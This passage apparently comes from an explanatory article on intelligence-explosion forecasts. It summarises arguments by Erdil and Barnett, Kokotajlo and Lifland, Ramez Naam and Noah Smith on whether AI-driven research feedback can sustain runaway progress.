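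Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise an earlier argument by Erdil and a colleague, Barnett, who thought that r was probably near or below 1 once experiments and data were taken into account, so software efficiency would rise less than tenfold before an explosion stalled. If superintelligence needed a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute, hardware would have to provide at least a 100-fold increase. A 100-fold increase would take about three and a half years if physical compute kept growing 3.75-fold a year, and more than 11 years if only chips improved, at 1.5-fold a year.

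Erdil and Barnett also expected AI research to need so many different skills that AI might automate most other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have the strongest reasons to automate their own research, and plenty of data to do it with. Results from 2026 partly support Kokotajlo and Lifland, since AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories but does poorly at many kinds of office work. Choosing research directions could still be one of the last skills AI acquires, as Erdil's argument suggests.

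The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. The estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Neither figure shows how strong the loop will be once AI does all the research.

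Naam argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report has since weakened that argument, though a doubled pace at one company is still far from runaway acceleration. The report is weaker evidence against Naam's other points, that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

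Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided about an intelligence explosion, but he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, whether or not one happens. He writes that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike".
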